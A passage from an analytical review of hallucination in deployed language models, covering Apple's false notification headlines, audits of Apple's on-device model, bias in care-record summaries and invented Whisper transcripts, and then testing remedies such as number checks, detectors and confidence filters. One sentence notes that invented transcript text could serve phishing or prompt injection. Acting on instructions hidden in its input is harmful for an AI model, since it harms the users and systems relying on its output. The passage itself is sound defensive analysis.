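The size of the gain is less certain. The model gave 99 correct answers instead of 88, and by a rough calculation the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The author also tried several amounts of generated text and reported the one that worked best, which tends to overstate the gain. A follow-up article, CFA Institute's *How GenAI-Powered Synthetic Data Is Reshaping Investment Workflows* (2025), reports an F1 score of 82.4% on a separate test set, but gives no score on that set for the model trained without generated text. It also notes that too much generated text made performance worse.

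The effect on rare classes is unknown. Only 12 of the 822 real training examples were neutral, and GPT-4o's sentences should have added roughly 36 more, but the 117 test sentences included no neutral ones.

A gain of 10 points is also large for a dataset of this size. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, a survey by Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), reports that adding 100 generated examples to 100 real ones improved classifiers by 3 to 26 points. With 1,000 real examples, the improvement was under 5 points, and some tasks showed none. A developer with several hundred real examples should probably expect a smaller gain than the case study found.

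## Observation of deployed summarisers and transcribers

Since 2024, some iPhones have used a small language model to summarise notifications on the lock screen, and nobody checks the summaries before they appear. In December 2024, some readers received a summary, shown next to the BBC's logo, with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself (BBC, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*).

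A case like this proves that errors reach real users. It usually can't provide an error rate, because people report strange summaries but not the thousands of ordinary ones. It also rarely shows whether anyone made a worse decision. Researchers can measure a rate by running the same model on a fixed sample, but the sample may not resemble everyday use.

### False headlines on the lock screen

According to a 2024 technical report from Apple, the model that writes the summaries runs on the device. It has about 3 billion parameters, roughly as many as the larger model in Byrd's trading study, and Apple compressed it to an average of 3.7 bits per weight. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, specializes it for summarizing emails, messages and notifications.

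Apple's trained graders rated 74.9% of its notification summaries good and 10.0% poor. A summary was rated poor if it failed any of five criteria, including readability, completeness and agreement with the original, so the share with invented or distorted content could be well below 10%. Apple also found that the model tended to answer questions in a message instead of summarizing them, and added training examples to discourage this.

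Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports other false alerts with the BBC's logo, which announced that Luke Littler had won a darts final that had not yet been played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Willison (2024) mentions that the feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". This is a misreading of context, since the headline did concern Netanyahu and an arrest.

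Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* quotes a summary of Washington Post alerts that began "Pete Hegseth fired; Trump tariffs impact inflation". The claim about Hegseth was false. As the format shows, the model sometimes had to fit several stories into one line. This may have given it more chances to mix them up, but a few examples aren't enough to establish that.

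The BBC complained in December. Apple promised in January to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. After more criticism, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for other apps, displayed in italics.

Apple restored news summaries in iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* reports that users now choose which app categories to include, and that those who choose news see a red warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning. Apple also updated the on-device model, which still has about 3 billion parameters, and trained it to work at 2 bits per weight (Apple, 2025). These sources don't show whether false headlines have become rarer.

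A few famous errors are compatible with almost any error rate. If phones displayed ten million news summaries a day and one in 100,000 was false, 100 false summaries would appear every day, and journalists would need to notice only a few of them. The known readers in these cases were people, and many of them could recognize a false headline about a famous person. They would have been less likely to notice an error in a summary of a landlord's message.

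### Audits of Apple's model in 2026

Two audits have since tested Apple's on-device model on larger samples. Both used Apple's interface for app developers, which gives access to the general model but not to the adapter that writes notification summaries. The results therefore apply to apps that other companies build on the model, but only loosely to Apple's notification summaries.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, gave it 310 harmless texts to summarize, including emails and news stories. They also asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. An LLM judge decided whether each summary agreed with its source, and no person checked the verdicts.

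| Model | Summaries that agreed with the source | Texts it refused to summarize | False premises it answered confidently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 86.2% | 18.4% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.3% | 0% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Ministral 3B | 68.1% | 0% | 7.3% |

Apple's model has the highest faithfulness rate, 86.2%, but that figure appears to exclude its 57 refusals, since it matches 218 faithful summaries out of the other 253 texts. If so, the model faithfully summarised only about 70% of all the texts, a smaller share than Gemma 3 4B. A program that needs a summary every time would do better with Gemma, at least on this sample. Llama 3.2 3B, which Byrd used, was unfaithful about a quarter of the time, even though the task didn't ask for an opinion.

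Pandey and colleagues also tested whether wrong answers look different from right ones. They trained a classifier to tell them apart in 3,019 short, confident answers from Apple's model, using 15 visible features such as length and hedging. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so these features barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The test covered answers to questions rather than summaries, but it suggests that users mainly report errors that clash with something they already know.

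For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the nonprofit AI Forensics had Apple's model summarize 900 short scenarios that did not specify which person a statement was about. The model invented a link between the statement and a particular person in 15% of them, compared with 6% for Google's much smaller Gemma 3 1B. In one example from The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, one of two clients has tested positive for something, and the summary assigns the result to the client who is gay.

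Of roughly 135 invented links, 72% followed a stereotype. If the model had picked one of two people at random, about half would have, and with this many links the difference is too large to be chance. For Gemma, 59% of about 54 invented links followed a stereotype, a difference from half that could be chance.

In 8,000 summaries of made-up news stories, the model kept the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time when the protagonist was white and 89% of the time when the protagonist was Asian. Each summary could be accurate on its own, but a program that used them to count how often each group appeared in the news would get the wrong totals.

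AI Forensics deliberately wrote ambiguous scenarios and, as AppleInsider points out, acknowledges that real notifications may be worded differently. The 15% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often summaries of ordinary messages go wrong, and The Decoder's headline about stereotypes reaching millions of devices goes beyond what the test showed.

### Care records in London

Omissions can also matter when a summary influences how much care a person gets. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with real records that social workers wrote for a London council between 2010 and 2020. Care services in Britain and the United States use language models to summarize notes, but Rickman's study was an experiment, and no care worker acted on the summaries it generated.

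Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people's needs and made a male and a female version of each, identical except for gender. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two older models, BART and T5, then summarized both versions at six length settings. The records were 200 to 500 words long because longer ones overloaded the consumer graphics card.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. Gemma did, as in these pairs:

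| Summary of the male version | Summary of the female version |
|---|---|
| Treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | Had "subsequent health complications" |
| "Unable to access the community" | "Able to manage her daily activities", despite mobility and memory problems |
| A 78-year-old man "with a complex medical history" | A 78-year-old "living alone in a town house" |

Single pairs of summaries prove little, because the models ran with some randomness and would have produced two different summaries even of the same text, so the totals are better evidence. Across all of Gemma's summaries, "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. Gemma also used about 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men. The average summary contained 4.1 physical health words if it was about a man and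 3.9 if it was about a woman, a much smaller difference than the examples suggest.

Few of these differences came from invention. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms in 29,616 summaries from all four models and found 18 cases, about one in 1,650, where a summary contained a diagnosis that was not in the record. The search would have missed other inventions, such as a fall that never happened. A hallucination check would generally pass the phrase "subsequent health complications", because it is true.

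Councils allocate care according to need, and Rickman warns that a care manager who reads the vaguer summary might therefore give a woman less help, or give it later. An in-person assessment should correct some of this, though Rickman doubts it would correct everything. The study did not measure effects on decisions.

Rickman scored the summaries with a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, which rated Gemma's summaries of women about 4 percentage points more positive than those of men with the same needs. This difference could more directly affect a program that sorted cases by tone. If the program put the most negative summaries first, men would tend to move ahead of women with the same needs.

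### Invented speech in Whisper transcripts

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, turns speech into text. Its weights are open and it can run on a laptop, but because it is a speech model, findings about it apply only partly to models that describe tables and records. Its encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the words one token at a time, much as a language model does. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, attributes Whisper's invented text to the decoder, which continues with text that is likely given its training when the sound contains little or no speech.

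A language model that has to explain why someone sold shares, given only a list of orders, is in a similar position to Whisper transcribing silence, because the list doesn't include the reason. But the list does contain other information, and a task such as adding up ten orders has no equivalent in transcription. Whisper's error rates therefore can't be used to estimate those of a model that writes about data.

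The best-known measurement comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sent 13,140 short recordings to OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper in April and May 2023. The recordings came from research interviews, some with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings twice and checked by hand the transcripts that differed between runs and contained extra words.

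Koenecke and colleagues confirmed invented passages in Whisper's transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%, about five per hour of audio. In one recording, the speaker talks about calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper adds a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". They judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, for example because they described violence or made up a medical condition. Whisper invented text more often for people whose speech contained longer pauses, as it often does with aphasia.

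The true rate in this sample was probably higher than 1.4%. The method could detect invented text only when it differed between the two Whisper runs, so it would have missed a stock phrase such as "Thank you for watching!" if it appeared in both.

Later studies used audio without speech, so any words in the transcript were invented. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest hallucination rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a much lower one from Barański and colleagues. All figures below are for Whisper large-v3.

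| Test | Audio without speech | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Various sounds | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of background noise in a quiet room | 61.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Various sounds | 86.9% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of other sounds | 89.9% |
| Zolkepli | 600 clips of music | 97.0% |

The rate depends on which sounds are used and what counts as text. Zolkepli's figures include only outputs that contain words. If a lone full stop also counts, the rate is 100% for all three sets.

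Ordinary recordings give far lower rates, which vary widely. Zolkepli searched existing collections for transcripts with obvious faults, such as words where a separate program detected no speech. The share of faulty clips was 54.7% for noisy YouTube audio, 2.9% for meetings, 0.4% for company conference calls and 0.01% for carefully recorded reading. A hospital or call center could not predict its own rate from these figures and would have to test its own recordings.

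Training a model to output less text when no one is speaking can also make it omit real speech. One version of Whisper, fine-tuned for Malay on data that included non-speech audio, wrote words for only 16.7% of the quiet-room clips but returned nothing for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. A program that reads the transcripts would miss what those people said.

Standard accuracy scores can hide both problems. The usual measure, word error rate, adds up wrong, extra and missing words, so an invented nine-word sentence counts the same as nine stray filler words. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, which compares six commercial services. All six had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia, so the disadvantage is not limited to Whisper. The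 transcripts date from October 2023, but newer versions may do better.

### Who acted on the transcripts

Whisper was already widely used in medicine when these results appeared. In an Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) found that hospitals were still adopting it. Schellmann also worked on the study with Koenecke. IT Brew (2024) reported that about 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, although OpenAI advises caution in high-risk fields. Those numbers indicate how many people could have encountered an invented sentence in a medical note, but not how many did or whether a patient received the wrong treatment.

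Developers commonly train new speech models on Whisper's transcripts of large collections of recordings, after filtering out the obviously invented text. Zolkepli argues that the new model will still tend to invent text, because it never sees an example where the right answer is to write nothing. This is plausible, but it may not hold for every model trained this way. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that Distil-Whisper, which was trained on filtered Whisper transcripts, invents less than the original on long recordings.

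An invented sentence could also steer a program that reads the transcript. Koenecke and colleagues found some invented instructions to visit a website, and they warn that such text could help with phishing or prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a language model in its input. They describe this as a risk and do not claim that it had happened.

None of the cases from Apple, the London council or Whisper includes a program that made a trade or payment, refused a request or raised an alarm because of a false sentence. This may have happened elsewhere in 2025 or 2026. Outsiders would find it harder to notice than a false headline on a phone, because a mistaken trade looks like any other trade. To trace the error, the firm would have to keep the source data and the generated text along with its record of the trade.

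## Tests of remedies

A firm that keeps the source data for every post can trace a bad trade afterwards. It can also check the text before anything acts on it, or arrange the work so that the model never handles the numbers.

### Keeping numbers out of the model's hands

For simple records, a program can fill in a template. It counts the morning's orders for Velden Paper and puts the results into a fixed sentence, such as "Ten sell orders, 120 shares in all." This takes almost no computation, and the total is correct if the code is correct. Carletti and colleagues wrote their summaries this way. But 50,000 posts from a handful of templates would sound alike, and a classifier trained on them might perform poorly on other wording.

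Slots keep some of the variety in the model's wording. The model writes "A quiet morning for COMPANY, with only COUNT sell orders for SELL_TOTAL shares", and a program replaces the words in capitals with values from the data. The program should also reject any draft with a digit or number word outside a slot. This check blocks invented numbers such as 10,000, but the model can still pick the wrong slot or put a wrong claim, such as "buyers are moving in", next to a correct sell total.

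Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a looser arrangement. The model writes the numbers itself but tags each one with the identifier of a record, and a separate program checks the number against that record. The designer decides what counts as a match: the exact value, a rounded one, a different unit, or a close value if the number is preceded by "about". If the record gives Philippine growth as 5.7%, "6%" passes only under a rule that allows rounding to whole percentages. Numbers that have no tag or fail the check never get a "verified" mark. The display software adds the mark, so the model can't forge it.

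Solatorio proves that the checking program never verifies a number without a matching record. The proofs don't establish how often a given model will tag its numbers properly, and Solatorio warns that poor tagging would leave many numbers unverified. The marks on verified numbers are meant for human readers, so a trading program would need its own rule to ignore unmarked numbers.

In forecasting, a numerical program can produce all the values, so that the language model only chooses among them. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, LAFP. An existing forecasting model, Chronos or TimesFM, proposes eight continuations of a series over the next stretch of time. A language model reads the accompanying text, decides whether it is relevant to that stretch, and if so ranks the eight. The forecasting model then extends a promising candidate to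 the end of the forecast period, and the language model scores the finished forecast from 0 to 9. High scores steer the search towards similar candidates, and after 64 rounds the system picks its answer from the forecasts it has collected.

The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. Context-is-Key has 71 tasks in which the text contains information that the past values lack, and Time-MMD pairs time series from nine fields with reports. The scores measure error, so lower is better, but the two benchmarks use different scales.

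| Method | Context-is-Key, Chronos | Context-is-Key, TimesFM | Time-MMD, Chronos | Time-MMD, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model alone | 0.274 | 0.254 | 1.883 | 0.863 |
| Language model scores 64 finished forecasts | 0.277 | 0.256 | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| LAFP | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.744 | 0.772 |
| LAFP without the ranking | 0.284 | 0.260 | 0.946 | 0.751 |
| LAFP without the search | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.764 | 0.782 |

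LAFP did at least as well as the forecasting model alone in all 16 combinations of four language models, two forecasting models and two benchmarks. The gains on the Context-is-Key benchmark were small, at 1% to 6%.

The 60% drop in error on Time-MMD with Chronos probably makes LAFP look much better than it is. The forecasting model alone gave one random forecast per case, while LAFP took its five best-rated forecasts and returned the one closest to the middle of all 64. Choosing a central forecast reduces error even if the ratings are uninformative, so a fairer baseline would be the middle of 64 forecasts without a language model. The value of the search is also uncertain, because the second and last rows describe nearly the same procedure, yet their scores with Chronos differ by about 0.01, roughly as much as LAFP gains from searching.

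The evidence on misleading text is more relevant to hallucination. Nguyen and colleagues added sentences from unrelated tasks to the Context-is-Key text. Error rose by about 20% when a language model wrote the forecast directly and by 29% when it reasoned first, but by only 2% for LAFP. A misleading sentence can shift LAFP towards a worse candidate, but it can't add a new number to the forecast.

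That protection also prevents LAFP from predicting zero when the text includes news that a factory will close, unless one of the candidates falls to zero. Letting Qwen2.5-7B reason and write the numbers itself gave the best score on Context-is-Key, 0.220, but the same method with three other models did 27% to 134% worse than TimesFM alone. LAFP also took 81 to 121 seconds per forecast on two data-center graphics cards, while asking the model directly took half a second. LAFP would be fast enough for a daily sales forecast, but too slow for Byrd's sentiment agent, which made a decision about once a minute.

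### Checking numbers against the orders

When a model has to write its own numbers, ordinary code can look them up afterwards. Suppose the ten orders behind the post about 10,000 Apple shares were all sell orders, with the same sizes as the Velden Paper orders and prices from $223.58 to $223.64. A number check could work like this:

1. Calculate the permitted values: the number of orders, each size and price, the lowest and highest price, and the total shares on each side.
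2. Extract every number in the post together with its unit, including forms such as "10K" and "ten thousand".
3. Look for each number among the permitted values with the same unit, allowing for rounding.
4. Reject the post if any number has no match.

| Number in the post | Unit | Match in the orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223.58 | Dollars | Lowest price | Accept |
| 223.64 | Dollars | Highest price | Accept |
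| 10,000 | Shares | None; the total is 120 | Reject the post |

A single unmatched number stops the post. The check would have missed "in a matter of minutes", which has no digits but may be wrong, since ten orders for Apple can arrive within a second.

The list of permitted sums has to stay short, because a check that allowed any combination of orders would accept most small invented totals. Ten orders can be combined in 1,023 ways, and with these sizes the sums include every multiple of five from 5 to 120.

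Byrd's other faulty post mentions heavy selling at three prices, and its writer goes short while waiting for a bounce. If the three prices are in the orders, the post would pass because every number matches. To catch the contradiction, a developer could have the model state its position and the expected price direction in separate fields, then reject "short" combined with "up". But that only works for contradictions that someone has anticipated.

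Matching numbers to their source data gets harder as the data grow. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numbers in papers written by AI research agents and compared them with the agents' own result files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A post that gives the right price for the wrong company has the same fault. A plain search for the value accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers in the study.

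Their remedy also compares the words around the number. If C is the set of words near the number in the paper and E is the set attached to a matching value in the files, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The program repeats the calculation for up to ten nearby false values, and certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than all of their scores. In one paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it.

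Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, human annotators could trace 78 (92%) to the right source. But it certified only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the others were traceable too, so a system that discarded everything uncertified would lose a lot of good text. The program also skips whole numbers, because most are counts or years, so it would never have examined "10,000 shares". Anyone using it to check posts about trades would need to change that.

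Some invented claims contain no number. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, give the example "maintained stable debt levels", written about a company whose debt the input does not describe. They distinguish such claims from currency amounts, which simple pattern matching can find, and from figures like "growth of 11%", which must be checked against the source.

The check takes negligible time compared with generating the post and needs no graphics card. The main added work is replacing rejected posts. A template sentence is a sensible substitute, because dropping the posts could leave gaps in the busiest minutes if the model hallucinates more then.

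### Small models as detectors

A detector is a model that compares a text with its source and flags whatever the source does not support. It can catch wrong words as well as wrong numbers.

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a task similar to Byrd's, in which a model turns a tool's structured output into a reply. Llama 3.2 3B, two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma 4 26B-A4B wrote 9,163 replies, and LLM judges found faults in 2,155 (24%). About a third of the faulty replies left out something the user needed. Unsupported additions made up 30% of the faulty replies and contradictions 14%, or roughly 7% and 3% of all replies. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers reviewed only a sample of the cases in which the first two judges disagreed.

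Detectors with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters reached average F1 scores of 93 and 95 after training on examples similar to the test data. When trained instead on RAGTruth, an older collection of faulty answers and summaries, they scored 68 and 72. GPT-4o scored 65 without training for the task. The highest scores probably overstate the detectors' accuracy, since many of the errors in both the training and the test data came from the same deliberate edits. Still, a detector trained on the kind of record it will check seems far better than a ready-made one.

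Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Beyond Document Grounding*. Their 2-billion-parameter detector had an F1 score of 0.91 on answers about the output of programming tools and 0.82 on RAGTruth. An existing detector, MiniCheck-7B, flagged practically every answer containing code. Because half of those answers were faulty, it had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.67, even though it barely distinguished faulty answers from correct ones.

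Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, show that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks the faulty characters, words, names or sentences and on how the benchmark measures agreement.

Someone running a system benefits from knowing how many false alarms a detector raises on ordinary text. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real reviews of scientific papers, 20 of which contained a hallucination. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found all 20 but also flagged 252 reviews that contained none.

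The next table applies the rates from that test to 500,000 posts, about as many as Byrd made in advance. It relies on two guesses, that 5% of the posts contain an invented detail and that the detectors do as well on posts as on reviews.

| Detector | Faulty posts flagged, of 25,000 | Sound posts flagged, of 475,000 | Share of flags that are right | Faulty share of the posts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
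| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 20,000 | 109,725 | 15% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 25,000 | 104,975 | 19% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, hosted | 21,250 | 1,425 | 94% | 0.8% |

The 0% for Qwen3-32B rests on just 20 cases, so its true detection rate could be as low as 83%.

At 30 seconds per post, a person would need about 1,080 hours to review everything that the 7-billion-parameter detector flagged. Discarding the flagged posts takes much less work, since generating 35% more posts would make up the loss. But if the detector flags alarming posts more readily than calm ones, the remaining feed will be too positive, and a program that adds up sentiment will base its trades on that bias.

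A bigger detector may not be much more accurate. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, built detectors from seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. All seven had a balanced accuracy between 72% and 75% on the RAGTruth collection. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty texts caught and the share of sound texts passed. On a collection that none had trained on, it was 67% to 70%. The texts came from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the figures may differ for text from current models.

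Detection is possible without a graphics card, though slow. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran a model with 184 million parameters on a laptop processor to judge whether texts followed from their sources. It checked 3.9 texts a second, so 500,000 posts would take about 36 hours. Combined with a measure of similarity, the model did fairly well on short answers, scoring 0.87 where guessing gives 0.5. It scored only 0.57 on summaries of long articles, partly because the setup cut off most of each article. Splitting the articles into pieces raised the score to 0.68 but took about 20 times as much work. Ten orders would fit without splitting. The errors in this test came from ChatGPT, which was told to write plausible falsehoods, and a small model's accidental errors may look different.

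### Comparing several drafts

A system can also have the model write the same post several times and compare the versions. This method needs no detector or source data, and it works well when the hallucinated details differ from one version to the next.

Comparing drafts, like the double reports of large sales, can miss an error that the model repeats. If a batch of orders leads the model to invent a large sale in 30% of drafts, five drafts will all contain it only 0.2% of the time. If the rate is 95%, all five will contain it 77% of the time. An error caused by a strong association, such as the one between a run of sell orders and "dumping", may well appear in nearly every draft. With greedy decoding, the drafts should be identical, which makes the comparison useless.

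Ricco and colleagues also used the scatter among answers to sort right from wrong, putting each question to ten small models 150 times. They converted each answer into a point in space, with similar answers close together, and labelled 30 to 50 answers per question as right or wrong. They then found the direction that best separated the two groups and used it to classify the remaining answers, with F1 scores above 90%. However, they left out questions that the model got wrong every time. The method also needs new labels for every question, so it doesn't suit a system in which each batch of orders appears once.

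Methods that need no labels give mixed results. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, a resampling method called SelfCheck-NLI scored between 53 and 92 out of 100, depending on the test. A developer would have to try it on the actual task.

Every extra draft takes as long to generate as the first. At the 75 tokens a second that Meta measured for Muse Glimmer, generating 500,000 posts of 60 tokens each would take 4.6 days without reasoning, and generating five drafts of each would take 23 days. Processing many posts at once would shorten both times.

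### Leaving doubtful details out

A system can also publish only text that passes a confidence check. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) tested this with two models of about 2 billion parameters, which checked answers to roughly 100 questions about the staff handbook of the retailer Lane Crawford. For each sentence in an answer, the system measured how likely the model was to output "yes" when asked whether the handbook supported the sentence. It accepted the answer only if the combined score passed a threshold.

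With a strict threshold, MiniCPM accepted 53% of the right answers, and 92% of the answers it accepted were right. So out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it would accept 53 right ones and about five wrong ones. Using both models together gave similar precision and lost fewer right answers. Partly wrong answers, such as one with the correct opening hours but the wrong days, were harder to catch. Cheung chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same answers used to test them, so the results would probably be worse on new answers.

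Losing almost half of the good text can be worthwhile if errors are common or harmful enough. The earlier scoring gives one point for a right answer and subtracts L points for a wrong one. Publishing all 200 answers then scores 100 − 100L points, and using the gatekeeper scores about 53 − 4.6L, so the gatekeeper is better whenever L is more than about 0.5. If only 5% of answers are wrong, the gatekeeper is better only when L is more than about 9. A firm whose model rarely makes errors should therefore use a strict filter only where an error would be very harmful.

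A model that leaves out unsupported details by itself takes less work to use, but fine-tuning can make it start adding them. Li and Liu asked Mistral 7B to summarize financial texts that contained no absolute amounts. The standard model invented a currency amount in 0.8% of its summaries. After fine-tuning on financial writing, with or without extra training in arithmetic, it did so in 90% to 100% of them. Some invented figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", recurred in summaries of unrelated texts.

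More training of the same kind did not clearly solve the problem. A version trained on 3.5 times as many writing examples invented amounts in 65% of the 240 test summaries, compared with 83% for the first version, but part of the drop came from the model getting stuck repeating sentences, which left less room for figures. These results are a reason for caution about distillation, despite its success in describing records. After any fine-tuning, it makes sense to give the model a few inputs that contain no amounts and count how many amounts it invents.

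### Correcting an average instead of the text

Sometimes a firm only needs to know how often something happens, such as the share of trading windows in which sellers outnumber buyers. It can then correct the overall figure without fixing each faulty post. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

Let f(X_i) be what post i reports, coded as 1 if it says that sellers outnumber buyers and 0 if not. Let Y_j be the truth for post j, which someone has checked by hand. With N posts altogether and n checked ones, chosen at random, the corrected estimate is

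estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X_i) + (1/n) Σ (Y_j − f(X_j))

The first part is the average over all the posts, and the second is the average error in the checked sample.

Suppose 58% of 500,000 posts contain the claim that sellers outnumber buyers. A person checks 400 of the posts against the orders and finds 24 that contain the claim when it is false and 8 that omit it when it is true. The average error is (8 − 24)/400, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected share is 54%, with a 95% margin of about 2.7 points either way. The 400 checked posts alone would give a margin of about 4.9 points, so including the unchecked posts makes the estimate more precise. At a minute per post, the checking takes less than seven hours.

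The corrected estimate is more precise than one from the checked sample alone only if the model's errors vary less than the true values do, which may not be the case for rare events. In the earlier example, 2% of windows contained a large sale, and the model falsely reported one in 5% of the others. With 400 checked posts, the standard error would be 1.1 points for the corrected estimate and 0.7 points for the checked posts alone, so the firm would get a more precise estimate by leaving out the other 499,600 posts.

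The correction shows that wrong reports of selling outnumber missed ones by about 20,000 in the whole set, but it doesn't identify which reports are wrong, so it can't fix individual decisions. A program that trades on each post as it arrives will still act on every false report. The correction also applies only to the model, prompt and kind of data in the sample, so a new version of the model requires a new sample.

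In this example, code could count the buyers and sellers in every window, so nobody would need to check them by hand. The method is more useful when a person has to judge what is true, for instance whether a customer's complaint is serious.

### Acting only when text and data agree

The last precaution is to give the program that makes the decision both the post and the source data. Carletti and colleagues found that language models weigh text against numbers inconsistently, so ordinary code is a better choice for the comparison. Here is a simple rule: work out one direction from the tone of the post and another from the orders, and trade only if they match. On the morning when all ten orders for Velden Paper were to sell, it would give these results:

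| Post | Direction from the post | Direction from the orders | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buyers are moving into Velden Paper, with ten orders this morning." | Buy | Sell | None |
| "Ten small sell orders for Velden Paper this morning, 120 shares in all." | None | Sell | None |
| "A pension fund just dumped 5,000 shares of Velden Paper." | Sell | Sell | Sell |
| "Heavy selling, so I'm going short and waiting for the bounce." | Sell | Sell | Sell |

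The rule stops the reversed post, but not the exaggerated or the illogical one. Adding the number check would stop the pension fund post. The rule also blocks some trades that would have been right, and how many depends on how often the two directions differ. A trial on generated posts would need to count both the bad and the good trades that the rule blocks.

LAFP has a related safeguard. If the language model classifies the text as irrelevant to a stretch of the forecast, or gives an answer that the software can't read, the system picks a candidate at random, as the forecasting model would by itself. This protects against irrelevant text more than false text, since a false report of a large sale would look highly relevant.

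A firm that can already work out the direction from the orders might not need the post. Text is more useful when it adds information that isn't in the orders, such as news of a lawsuit, but then the firm can't use the orders to confirm it, and the program also needs the original news report.
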